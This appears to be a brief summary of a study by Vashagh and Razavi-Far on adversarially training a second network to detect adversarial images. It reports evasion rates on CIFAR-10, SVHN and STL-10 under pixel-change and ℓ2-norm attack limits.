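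Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose using a second network to check the first one's answers, and train it on attacks designed to fool both. When attacks had the same limit on pixel changes as in training, between 51% and 57% of successful attacks still passed the check, at a false alarm rate of about 5%. Without this training, 99.8% passed on CIFAR-10. When the attacks had a limit on the ℓ2 norm instead, which the training hadn't covered, about 95% of successful attacks passed on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but only 38% did on the third dataset, STL-10.
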